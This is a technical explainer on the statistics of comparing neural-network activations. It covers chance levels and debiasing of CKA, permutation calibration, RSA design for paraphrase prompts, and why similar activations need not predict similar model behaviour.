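Unrelated activations have a CKA above 0 even when no item or coordinate is extreme. In the earlier example, two unrelated sets of 5,000 random activations with 1,000 coordinates each scored 0.17. This chance level depends on the number of items and the number of directions in which the activations vary. It can exceed 0.9 with a few hundred prompts.

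### The chance level of linear CKA

Suppose two unrelated sets contain n items each, and the activations in both vary equally in D independent directions, with a variance of 1 in each. In CKA's two tables of dot products, K and L, each diagonal entry is an activation's squared length, or about D. The off-diagonal entries are positive or negative at random, and their squares average D. Ignoring the small effect of centering, the sums in the CKA formula are

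Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ≈ nD²

Σ Kᵢⱼ² ≈ Σ Lᵢⱼ² ≈ nD² + n²D

which gives

CKA ≈ D / (n + D)

The off-diagonal products cancel in the first sum, so all of it comes from the diagonal. Diagonal entries are large and positive in any set of activations, so they raise the score even if the two sets have nothing in common. If some directions vary more than others, the participation ratio replaces D.

| Participation ratio in both sets | 200 items | 2,000 items | 5,000 items |
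|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Many language models have activations with 4,096 coordinates, but trained activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the last row is a worst case. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance level of CKA on any data. The average CKA over all possible orders of one set's items is √(P₁P₂)/(n − 1), where P₁ and P₂ are the participation ratios of the two samples. A researcher can therefore calculate the chance level from the activations alone.

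Real agreement between the sets adds to this chance level. Let b be the chance level and c the CKA that an unlimited number of items would give. If the corresponding coordinates of the two sets are all equally correlated, the same calculation gives

CKA ≈ b + (1 − b)c

For a fixed number of items, b approaches 1 as the activations vary in more and more directions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score then also approaches 1, no matter how weak the real agreement is.

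Comparing subsets of different sizes can therefore show a difference in CKA where the real agreement is the same. Suppose two wordings of 200 arithmetic questions have a CKA of 0.40, and two wordings of 2,000 history questions have a CKA of 0.14. If the participation ratio is 100 in both cases, the real agreement is c = 0.1 for both. CKA can also rise from layer to layer while the real agreement stays the same, because the chance level rises with the participation ratio. With 200 prompts, the chance level is 0.05 in a layer with a participation ratio of 10 and 0.33 in a layer with a ratio of 100.

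Using more items reduces the bias. Lowering the chance level to 0.05 takes about 19 times as many items as the participation ratio, or 1,900 items for a ratio of 100. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) reports that 10,000 diverse images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet. It also compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and found that their similarities varied between datasets, so a large sample gives a reliable score only for the kind of item it contains.

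### Removing the diagonal

Debiased CKA, also called unbiased CKA, sets the diagonal of each table to zero. It then centers the remaining entries by subtracting from each one the sum of its row and the sum of its column, both divided by n − 2, and adding the sum of the whole table divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary CKA. The score can be negative, and its average over random pairings is exactly 0. Its typical distance from 0 under random pairing, calculated from a formula by Shi, Han and colleagues, is about 0.007 with 200 items and 0.08 with 20.

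Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a 1,024 × 1,024 table of random numbers with other random tables that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula for chance scores between sets of unequal width implies that ordinary CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Debiased CKA, which corrects for this bias, stayed near 0 in their comparison.

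They then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for correctly matched images than for shuffled ones. With magnetic recordings of brain activity for 1,854 images, there was no difference. Debiased CKA was near 0 for all shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched scans. Only debiased CKA reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble a classifier's early layers and later areas resemble its later ones.

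Debiasing also removes most of the effect of a single item that is extreme in both sets, because that effect comes from the item's dot product with itself. It doesn't remove the effect of a cluster of extreme items, such as the first tokens of 100 prompts, because their large dot products with one another lie off the diagonal.

Another bias remains when a researcher records only some of the coordinates. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA then comes out too low. If a researcher records Q coordinates from each of two large populations with a participation ratio of D, the score shrinks by a factor of about

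1 / (1 + (D − 1)/Q)

With D = 100 and Q = 100, two perfectly matching populations would score about 0.50. Chun and colleagues compared monkey recordings from separate groups of electrodes in the same brain region, where the correct score is 1. Both ordinary and debiased CKA scored well below 1, and the size of the gap depended on the number of electrodes.

Murphy and colleagues concluded from their random tables that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of coordinates. Chun and colleagues point out that this is true only when the real agreement is 0, because missing coordinates shrink the score and a score of 0 stays at 0. Their estimator corrects for both missing coordinates and a limited number of items, but it still has a small bias because it divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others. Researchers who study language models can usually record every coordinate,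 so they need this correction only if they keep a random subset to save memory.

### Searching for the best layer

Researchers who compare two models often don't know which layers correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest. The more pairs they try, the higher this maximum tends to be, even if all the layers are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum over M layer pairs exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ describes the spread of the chance scores. In their simulations with unrelated random layers, the maximum CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

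Reporting only the highest score from a search over layers inflates the result by chance, though the effect is small with enough items. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 independent chance scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. For debiased CKA, that is about 0.02 with 200 items but 0.25 with 20. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. Debiasing doesn't prevent it, because it corrects the average score, not the maximum. A researcher who compares two wordings at each of 32 layers and reports only the best layer has the same problem, with an expected increase of about two standard deviations.

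When searching over layers for the highest ordinary CKA score, differences between the layers can matter more than the number of layers. The search favours layers with a high participation ratio, because their chance level is higher.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test, which compares the real score with the scores of randomly paired items. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is:

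1. Compute the score with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the items in one set and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
4. Compute the calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)), where s is the real score.

The calibrated score is 0 for any result at or below the threshold τ, and 1 for a perfect match. A raw score of 0.98 with a threshold of 0.95 and a raw score of 0.73 with a threshold of 0.33 both become 0.6. Calibration roughly reverses the formula b + (1 − b)c, although τ is slightly higher than the average chance level b. It works for any similarity score with a known maximum, including scores that have no debiased version.

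The shuffled scores also give a p-value. It equals (b + 1) / (n + 1), where b is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one and n is the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.005.

If a researcher reports the highest score over many layer pairs, the calibration has to include the search. For each shuffle, the researcher puts one model's items in a new order, the same in every layer, then scores all the layer pairs again and keeps the highest result. The threshold comes from these maxima. Using the same order in every layer preserves the resemblance between layers, which affects how much a search can raise the score. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result doesn't fully correct for the search.

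### Do models share distances or only neighbours?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues retested it with the original design, using 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers.

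One of the scores was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. It finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each set of activations, then averages the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share over all items. For n items, its chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of model width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 items. RSA's chance level also stayed near 0 in the simulations.

The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes result comes from fewer models.

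| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These numbers measure a trend, not a level of similarity. After calibration, more capable language models still shared more neighbours with vision models, but the trend was much weaker for scores that depend on the whole geometry. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared global structure.

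They also conclude that the models match in which items are close but not in how close they are. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores of about 0. But a kernel this narrow can make each item similar only to itself. Every pair of models then scores near 1, with or without shuffling, so the test may have been unable to detect matching distances.

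In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued that the calibration itself could have removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and they found that the threshold for a maximum follows the highest chance level among all the layer pairs. The layers with the highest chance level need not be the ones with the highest real score. An invented example with two layer pairs shows the problem:

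| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer pair: CKA (chance level) | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.60 (0.10) |
| Second layer pair: CKA (chance level) | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.58 (0.55) |
| Highest CKA, calibrated with the highest chance level | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| First layer pair, calibrated separately | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The first layer pair has the highest CKA in both models, and its agreement is higher in the larger model. The calibrated maximum is still lower in the larger model, because the second pair's chance level is higher there.

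Shi, Han and colleagues measured how calibration changed the correlation between model size and the highest CKA in four families of language models. The correlation fell from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. In Pythia, where the raw scores rose faster than the chance level, it barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared models at the middle or last layer instead of searching over layers, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

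They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum reversed the trend, contrary to their prediction. The results also depend on clipping extreme values, which the original design does before scaling each activation to length 1. Without clipping, the middle-layer trends in BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

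The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA. Its average chance level is 0 in every layer, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. Shi, Han and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06 within each family after calibration, but Gröger and colleagues reported a correlation that fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The papers used different groups of models and different kinds of correlation, but this alone doesn't explain why calibration had such a large effect in the second paper.

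*From Plato to Aristotle* orders similarity tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the weaker one. If two models have identical distances between items, they also have the same order of distances, and therefore the same nearest neighbours. The reverse is not true, because stretching large distances more than small ones can lower CKA while leaving every item's neighbours unchanged. Studies that use tests of different strength can therefore reach different conclusions about the same models.

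But such stretching does not explain the differences between the actual vision and language models. Shi, Han and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict one model's squared distances from the other's, then replaced it with the best-fitting increasing curve. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch. Most of the remaining difference was in which items were closer together.

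Neighbour overlap also depends on sample size. When Shi, Han and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept k at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance overlap fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the observed overlap went from about twice the chance level to 14 times. The ten nearest items are closer in a larger set, so agreeing on them requires finer distinctions. Overlap stayed nearly constant when k grew in proportion to the number of items, at least for k of 10 and 100. Comparisons of neighbour overlap across sets of paraphrases should therefore report k and the number of items, and keep their ratio fixed.

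### What a permutation test can show about paraphrases

A permutation test can reject the hypothesis that the two sets of activations are unrelated. For paraphrases, this hypothesis is almost certainly false already. Shuffling might pair "What is the highest mountain in France?" with "In Japan, which river is the longest?" The correct partner has the same topic and most of the same words, so any trace of "France" or "mountain" in the activations will tend to raise the real score above the shuffled ones. Even word counts, computed without a language model, would pass the test.

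The test is easy to pass. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, all 204 pairs had p-values below 0.05, and most had the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles. A single shared outlier can also produce a significant result. In the earlier example where one long activation raised CKA to 0.97, shuffling would lower the average score to less than 0.01, because it would almost never pair the two long activations.

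The test also assumes the items are interchangeable. Suppose a dataset has 200 rows, with ten small variations of each of 20 questions. The variations of one question are not independent, so shuffling all the rows freely can make the p-value too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling so that these groups stay intact, for example by moving all ten variations of a question together.

Restricting the shuffle can also make the test more informative. If questions about mountains exchange partners only with other questions about mountains, the shuffled pairs still share a topic. A real score above the shuffled ones then shows that the two sets agree on something more specific, such as the country. That agreement could come from a shared word, such as "France", or from shared meaning. Shuffling can't separate these explanations, because the correct partner shares both. Separating them requires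 control pairs that share words but differ in meaning.

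## How the choice of prompts and distances decides an RSA result

The shared topics that make a shuffling test easy to pass can also raise an RSA score. Questions about different subjects tend to be far apart in both wordings, and this alone can produce a high correlation between the two lists of distances.

### Six questions on two topics

Suppose a researcher writes three geography questions (the highest mountain in France, the longest river in Japan, the capital of Kenya) and three arithmetic questions (17 + 25, 9 × 6, half of 84), each in two wordings. There are 15 pairwise distances among the six questions, and nine of those are between a geography question and an arithmetic question.

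| Pair of questions | Distance in wording A | Distance in wording B |
|---|---|---|
| mountain and river | 2 | 4 |
| mountain and capital | 3 | 3 |
| river and capital | 4 | 2 |
| sum and product | 2 | 4 |
| sum and half | 3 | 3 |
| product and half | 4 | 2 |
| each of the nine geography–arithmetic pairs | 10 | 10 |

The Pearson correlation over all 15 distances is 0.96. But within each topic, the closest pair in wording A is the farthest in wording B, and the correlation for the geography questions alone is −1. The 0.96 reflects only that the activations separate geography from arithmetic in both wordings, and a list of keywords could separate them too.

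Adding more questions doesn't help. Suppose the two wordings agree on topic and nothing else. Let p be the fraction of pairs that cross topics, g the gap between the average distance across topics and within them, and s the standard deviation of the distances around those averages. The expected correlation is then

r ≈ p(1 − p)g² / (p(1 − p)g² + s²)

With two large topics of equal size, p is about one half. A gap of two standard deviations then gives a correlation of about 0.5, and a gap of four gives 0.8, whether there are 50 questions or 5,000. One odd question can have a similar effect. If one question in 100 is seven standard deviations farther from all the others in both wordings, the correlation is about 0.49, even if the distances among the other 99 in one wording are unrelated to those in the other.

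*Dogs aren't Cars* describes the same problem for CKA in image models. When the images span many categories, agreement about the categories dominates the score, and the lowest-capacity models matched most closely. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the category signal and revealed disagreements between architectures. The choice of items also affects how well similarity tracks behaviour. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that, on single-domain datasets, similarity between image models correlated strongly with differences in their accuracy. The correlation varied widely on multi-domain datasets and was consistently low on specialized ones.

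### Choosing a distance

Unlike cosine distance, Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the activations as well as their directions. Suppose three questions have the activations (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1) in wording A, and (10, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in wording B. The cosine distances are 0, 1 and 1 in both wordings, so RSA gives a correlation of 1. The Euclidean distances are about 9, 1.4 and 10 in wording A and about 9, 10 and 1.4 in wording B, so RSA gives a correlation of −0.68.

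There is a case for using cosine distance in the middle of a transformer, because normalization divides each activation by its length before the next block uses it. But length still matters there, because each block adds its output to the activation, and the same output rotates a short activation more than a long one.

When all activations share a constant component of length M, and the rest of each activation is much shorter and at right angles to it, the cosine distance between two activations is approximately their squared Euclidean distance divided by 2M². The two distances then rank the pairs in nearly the same order, so switching between them hardly changes a rank-based RSA score. Comparing directions in the rest of the activation requires subtracting the shared mean first.

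Correlation distance doesn't solve this problem. If one coordinate out of 4,096 is 200 and the others average zero, it subtracts an average of only about 0.05, which leaves the large coordinate almost unchanged. The name can also cause confusion, as *Representational models* warns, because RSA normally uses a correlation to compare the two lists of distances, whichever distance measure produced them. Anyone reporting "RSA with Pearson correlation" should specify which step used the correlation.

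### Comparing the two lists of distances

The six invented questions give very different scores depending on how the lists of distances are compared. Kendall's τₐ, shown in the table, is the number of pairs of distances that have the same order in both wordings, minus the number that have the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs.

| Comparison | All six questions | Geography only |
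|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the lists | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | −1 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.85 | −1 |
| Kendall's τₐ | 0.40 | −1 |
| Linear CKA on the same activations | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Small differences affect a rank correlation more than a Pearson correlation. If the nine distances between topics varied slightly around 10, independently in the two wordings, the Pearson correlation would stay at about 0.96. The Spearman correlation would fall to about 0.67 on average, because it gives the difference between 9.99 and 10.01 as much weight as any other step in rank.

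Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, base the choice of measure on what a hypothesis predicts. A rank correlation suits a hypothesis that predicts only the order of the distances, and Kendall's τₐ is appropriate if it also predicts ties. Pearson correlation suits predictions about the relative sizes of differences between distances. The cosine requires a distance of 0 to mean that two items have the same underlying activation. Because all distances are positive, the cosine can be high even when their order is reversed, as in the geography column.

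The distances in a list are not independent, because moving one question changes its distance to every other question. With 100 questions, that affects 99 of the 4,950 distances. The usual significance test for a correlation assumes 4,950 independent observations, so a correlation of 0.03 would count as significant. Diedrichsen and colleagues derive how the errors in the distances vary together and use this to transform, or "whiten", the lists so that the dependence is removed. For ordinary squared Euclidean distances, the cosine between the whitened lists equals linear CKA. Whitening makes better use of the data, but it doesn't remove the effect of topic, as the CKA of 0.99 shows.

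*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole items instead of distances. For paraphrases, a researcher would draw 100 questions from the original 100 with replacement, leave out the distances between copies of the same question, compute RSA again and repeat this many times. The spread of the scores shows how much the result would vary with new questions of the same kind, but not with questions of a different kind.

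Averaging several phrasings to get one activation per question introduces another bias. Diedrichsen and colleagues explain that measurement noise in brain recordings makes distances too large on average. A model's activations don't normally have such noise, but variation among phrasings has the same effect. If the mountain question has two phrasings and every other question has ten, its average is less precise, so its distances will tend to be too large. If this happens in both wordings, it raises the RSA score. Using the same number of phrasings for every question reduces the problem. A more thorough solution is to estimate the difference between two questions separately from different phrasings and take the dot product of those estimates, so that independent errors cancel on average.

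### Similarity that is already in the inputs

Two images that look alike often have similar activations even in a network with random weights. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how large this effect can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random image classifiers by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one, and compared their first layers on 20 small photographs. The CKA between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a copy trained further on similar images.

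The correction subtracts the part of each table that can be predicted from the inputs. Let K be the table of distances or similarities among the activations and K⁰ the corresponding table for the raw inputs. The corrected table is K − αK⁰, where α is chosen to minimize the sum of its squared entries. After the correction, CKA was higher for the trained networks (0.72) than for the random ones (0.43), as expected.

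Cui and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish trained networks from random ones. They compared a network trained on a large photo collection with 50 networks trained on a smaller one, and counted how often the similarity exceeded the range for pairs of random networks. Across all blocks of layers, RSA similarity exceeded this range for an average of 2% of the trained pairs before the correction and 25% after it. For CKA, the average rose from 24% to 50%. In the deeper half of the network, no score exceeded the range for any trained pair, perhaps because the two collections contain different classes of objects.

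They also fine-tuned a multilingual language model to judge sentence similarity in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, then compared each version with the original model on sentences in the same language. They expected the model to change more for languages less similar to English. The rank correlation between CKA and a measure of closeness to English was −0.23, and the correction raised it to 0.72. Without the correction, CKA was high for Russian because the Russian test sentences gave both models similar distances.

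Applying this correction to paraphrases requires two input tables, one for each wording, because the wordings contain different words. Each table can hold either the word overlap between every two questions or the distances between their averaged token vectors before the first layer. A researcher can then predict both lists of activation distances from both tables, along with differences in length and topic, and correlate the residuals.

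The regression needs a constant term, which Cui and colleagues' formula doesn't include. Suppose the input table for the six questions contains 0 for pairs on the same topic and 1 for the others. Their formula reduces the distances of 10 between topics to 0 but leaves the distances of 2, 3 and 4 within topics unchanged, and the correlation is still 0.78. With a constant term, the distances within topics become −1, 0 and 1, and the correlation is −1.

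The correction can also remove too much or too little. Two questions about France share a word and part of their meaning, so removing the effect of the word may also remove some of the meaning. A word-overlap table counts no overlap between "mountain" and "peak", so the correction leaves their similarity in place. Cui and colleagues assume that input similarity has a simple additive effect, and they acknowledge that this assumption may fail in deeper layers. They also expect the correction to matter little when all the items come from one domain.

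### Features that take up more variance

Even with well-chosen questions, the distances may mostly reflect properties that are easy for the model to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to output an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

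Learning order explained part of the difference. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to arise because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These methods produce different activations for the same answer.

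To test RSA, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features of varying difficulty, with five random starts for each pair. They computed Euclidean distances between each network's activations for different inputs, then compared networks by the Pearson correlation between their distances. Two networks that both computed hard odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distances gave qualitatively similar results. If RSA reflected what networks compute, networks that output the same two features would have been the most similar, followed by networks with one feature in common.

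As in the earlier CKA example, a feature that accounts for only 10% of the variance hardly affects RSA with squared Euclidean distances, even though it may determine the model's answer. Lampinen and colleagues found that reversing a network's hard output took a smaller change to its activations than reversing its easy output.

They found similar biases in transformers trained on artificial sentences. Just before the output, a noun's identity took up much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. In questions about mountains, the country might take up more variance than the difference between "highest" and "lowest", but they didn't test this. The bias has exceptions. In some image networks, shape took up the most variance even though the networks learned colour first.

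### Equivalent activations with different distances

Distances can also differ between networks that perform a task equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, begin with four units that encode a direction on a circle. The units prefer directions 90 degrees apart, and each unit's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. If all four preferred directions are rotated by the same angle φ, a linear readout can still recover the input perfectly for any φ, provided its weights rotate too.

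With four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the dot product between activations is sin φ cos φ for neighbouring inputs and zero for opposite ones. At φ = 0, the activations for all pairs of inputs are equally far apart. At φ = 45 degrees, the distance is 1 for neighbouring inputs and about 1.41 for opposite ones. The distance table therefore depends on φ, even though φ doesn't affect how well the network can do the task.

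The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. With broad responses like these, the range of the cosine similarity between neighbouring inputs is (2/n) tan(π/n) when the number of units n is a multiple of four, which gives 0.5 for four units and about 0.02 for 16. The effect can remain large if each unit responds only to a narrow range, or if training makes many units respond alike. In one experiment, 15 units ended up with only four distinct preferred directions.

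Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active units, CKA fell as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91). A network's offset was not clearly related to its reconstruction error. Subtracting input similarity doesn't generally remove this effect. In the circle example, the distances between inputs are the same for every φ, so they can't explain why the activations differ.

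This result matters more for comparing models than for comparing paraphrases within one model, where the readout can't adjust to a different offset for each wording. The equivalence also requires a task with an exact symmetry, which few sets of ordinary questions have.

A network's table of dot products can also change while its output stays the same. For example, duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weight of each copy preserves the output but doubles that unit's contribution to the table. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove for networks with one hidden layer that a large class of changes that preserve the output amounts to adding, copying or rescaling features. The table is then the sum of an essential part, from features the function requires, and an auxiliary part, from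 features whose effects on the output cancel or are zero. In a wide enough network, the auxiliary part can be so large that the table closely matches that of a network computing something else. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a similar separation for linear networks.

*Contravariance Theory* builds on this decomposition to argue that networks with no redundant units will have matching task-relevant parts if the task is hard enough, but that the task-irrelevant part can still dominate raw RSA. Removing redundant copies and fixing the scale of each feature would reveal this match. Theiss and colleagues are less confident that hard tasks make networks alike, because models often grow with their tasks and may keep much spare capacity. They show that choosing the solution with the smallest weights can restore a unique table under certain conditions,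 but not that ordinary training finds that solution.

When comparing two wordings in one model, copied units can't explain a difference between the tables, because both tables use the same units. But copied units can still give an irrelevant property, such as politeness, a large weight. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows this kind of effect in simulations where shared but task-irrelevant variation dominated RSA. A measure restricted to the directions that determine the decision was mostly unaffected.

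### When RSA is useful, and which questions to include

When two systems share no coordinates, the alternative to RSA is to fit a map from one system's activations to the other's. Schütt and colleagues point out that such a map can have far more parameters than the data can determine. RSA avoids this problem, but this matters less when comparing two wordings of a prompt at the same layer of one model, because their activations already share coordinates.

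RSA can also compare competing explanations of the same distances. For paraphrases, a researcher can put both wordings of each prompt into one table and test whether shared meaning predicts the distances better than shared words, topic or length. Schütt and colleagues recommend comparing hypotheses this way because physically similar items tend to be similar in every representation, so even a poor hypothesis often does better than chance.

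An RSA comparison is most informative if the researcher chooses the prompts, distance and correlation before seeing the results. Three distances, three correlations and 32 layers give 288 possible scores, so picking the highest inflates the result more than searching over layers alone.

A good set of questions includes reversed pairs, such as "Is Paris north of Lyon?" and "Is Lyon north of Paris?" It also includes a paraphrase of the first question that shares few words with it, such as "Does Lyon lie south of Paris?" The first two questions should be closer together if activations mainly reflect words, while the first and third should be closer if activations mainly reflect meaning.

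The set should contain many such questions on one topic, or enough on each of several topics to analyse each topic separately. Within a topic, places, relations and answers should vary independently, so that "yes" doesn't always go with "north". Prompts should have similar lengths and the same final punctuation, and each style of wording should occur equally often with every kind of question. The set should also include several paraphrases of each question, to check that the result doesn't depend on one particular phrase.

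RSA can't show whether a question lies near its own paraphrase, so researchers should also use the same set to compare matched and mismatched pairs. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* describes such a measure for repeated recordings, which subtracts the average distance between matching items from the average distance between different ones. If a set of paraphrases covers only one topic, a positive result can't be due to topic, but it may still be due to shared words.

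## When similar activations lead to different behaviour, and the reverse

Shared words, topics and outliers can distort a similarity score, but even an undistorted score describes only the activations. A model's behaviour also depends on how later layers use them. A later layer can rely on a direction along which activations barely vary and ignore one along which they vary a lot.

### Directions that later layers use or ignore

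Suppose activations have two coordinates. The next layer ignores the first and outputs "yes" when the second is positive and "no" when it is negative. The table gives the activations for four questions in three wordings.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| 2 | (10, −1) | (10, −1) | (−10, −1) |
| 3 | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |
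| 4 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) | (10, −1) |

Wording B keeps the large coordinate of wording A and changes the small one for two questions. Wording C does the opposite.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of matched pairs | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, Pearson correlation) | above 0.999 | −0.51 |
| Questions with the same answer | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

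All three scores rank the wordings in the wrong order. More generally, if two activations differ by δ, the response of a next-layer unit with weights w changes by w · δ. For a δ of a given length, the size of this change can range from 0 to ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, depending on the angle between δ and w. Cosine similarity depends on how δ compares with the activations, but not on its angle to w.

### When the weights tie geometry to function

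*Contravariance Theory* and the work on copied units show that networks computing the same function can have different distance tables. *Not all solutions are created equal* derives exactly when this can happen in a linear network with one hidden layer, where the hidden activation is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. Many pairs of weight matrices reach the lowest possible training error, and the paper classifies them by what else they minimize. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

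| What the weights also minimize | Hidden activations | Table of dot products between items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | almost arbitrary | depends on the particular weights |
| Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary | depends on the particular weights |
| Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | unique up to rotation or reflection | follows from the training data |
| Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | unique up to rotation or reflection | follows from the training data |

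Braun, Grant and Saxe showed how loose the first two conditions are by arranging the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing any output. In these networks, the hidden layer can encode input differences that are irrelevant to the task, because W₂ cancels their effect. Two paraphrases could therefore be far apart in the hidden layer and still produce the same output.

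The last two conditions remove such differences. Under either one, the formulas imply that two training inputs have the same hidden activation exactly when they have the same output. Distances between activations still may not be proportional to differences in output, because W₂ stretches some directions more than others. The two conditions also give different distance tables unless the inputs vary equally in all directions, so RSA between two networks with the same function, one meeting each condition, can be constant but below 1.

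Small errors in the weights do the least damage under the third condition. Pressure to tolerate such errors would therefore tie geometry to function, but pressure to perform well on new data or tolerate noisy inputs would not. Language model training often penalizes large weights, which might have a similar effect, but the theorems cover only linear networks. In a nonlinear example, Braun and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 1,024 hidden units, then reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. They had to search for weights that did this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

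Language models with similar outputs can have dissimilar activations, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They consider models in which the probability of token y after prompt x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is the output vector for y. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities and their vectors span the full space, an invertible matrix maps one model's final activations to the other's. This isn't guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

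The proof starts with a model in which each prompt's activation points most closely towards the output vector of its most likely token. A second model has the same output vectors in a different order, and the activations of prompts that share a most likely token move with that token's vector. Every prompt therefore keeps its most likely token but gets new neighbours. Lengthening all the output vectors pushes the probability of the most likely token towards 1 in both models, so the KL divergence between them approaches 0, while the activations stay where they are. In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the vectors from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of activations, which is 1 when a linear map relates them, never exceeded 0.001.

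A similar rearrangement appeared in small image classifiers. One model placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, but their outputs were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1.

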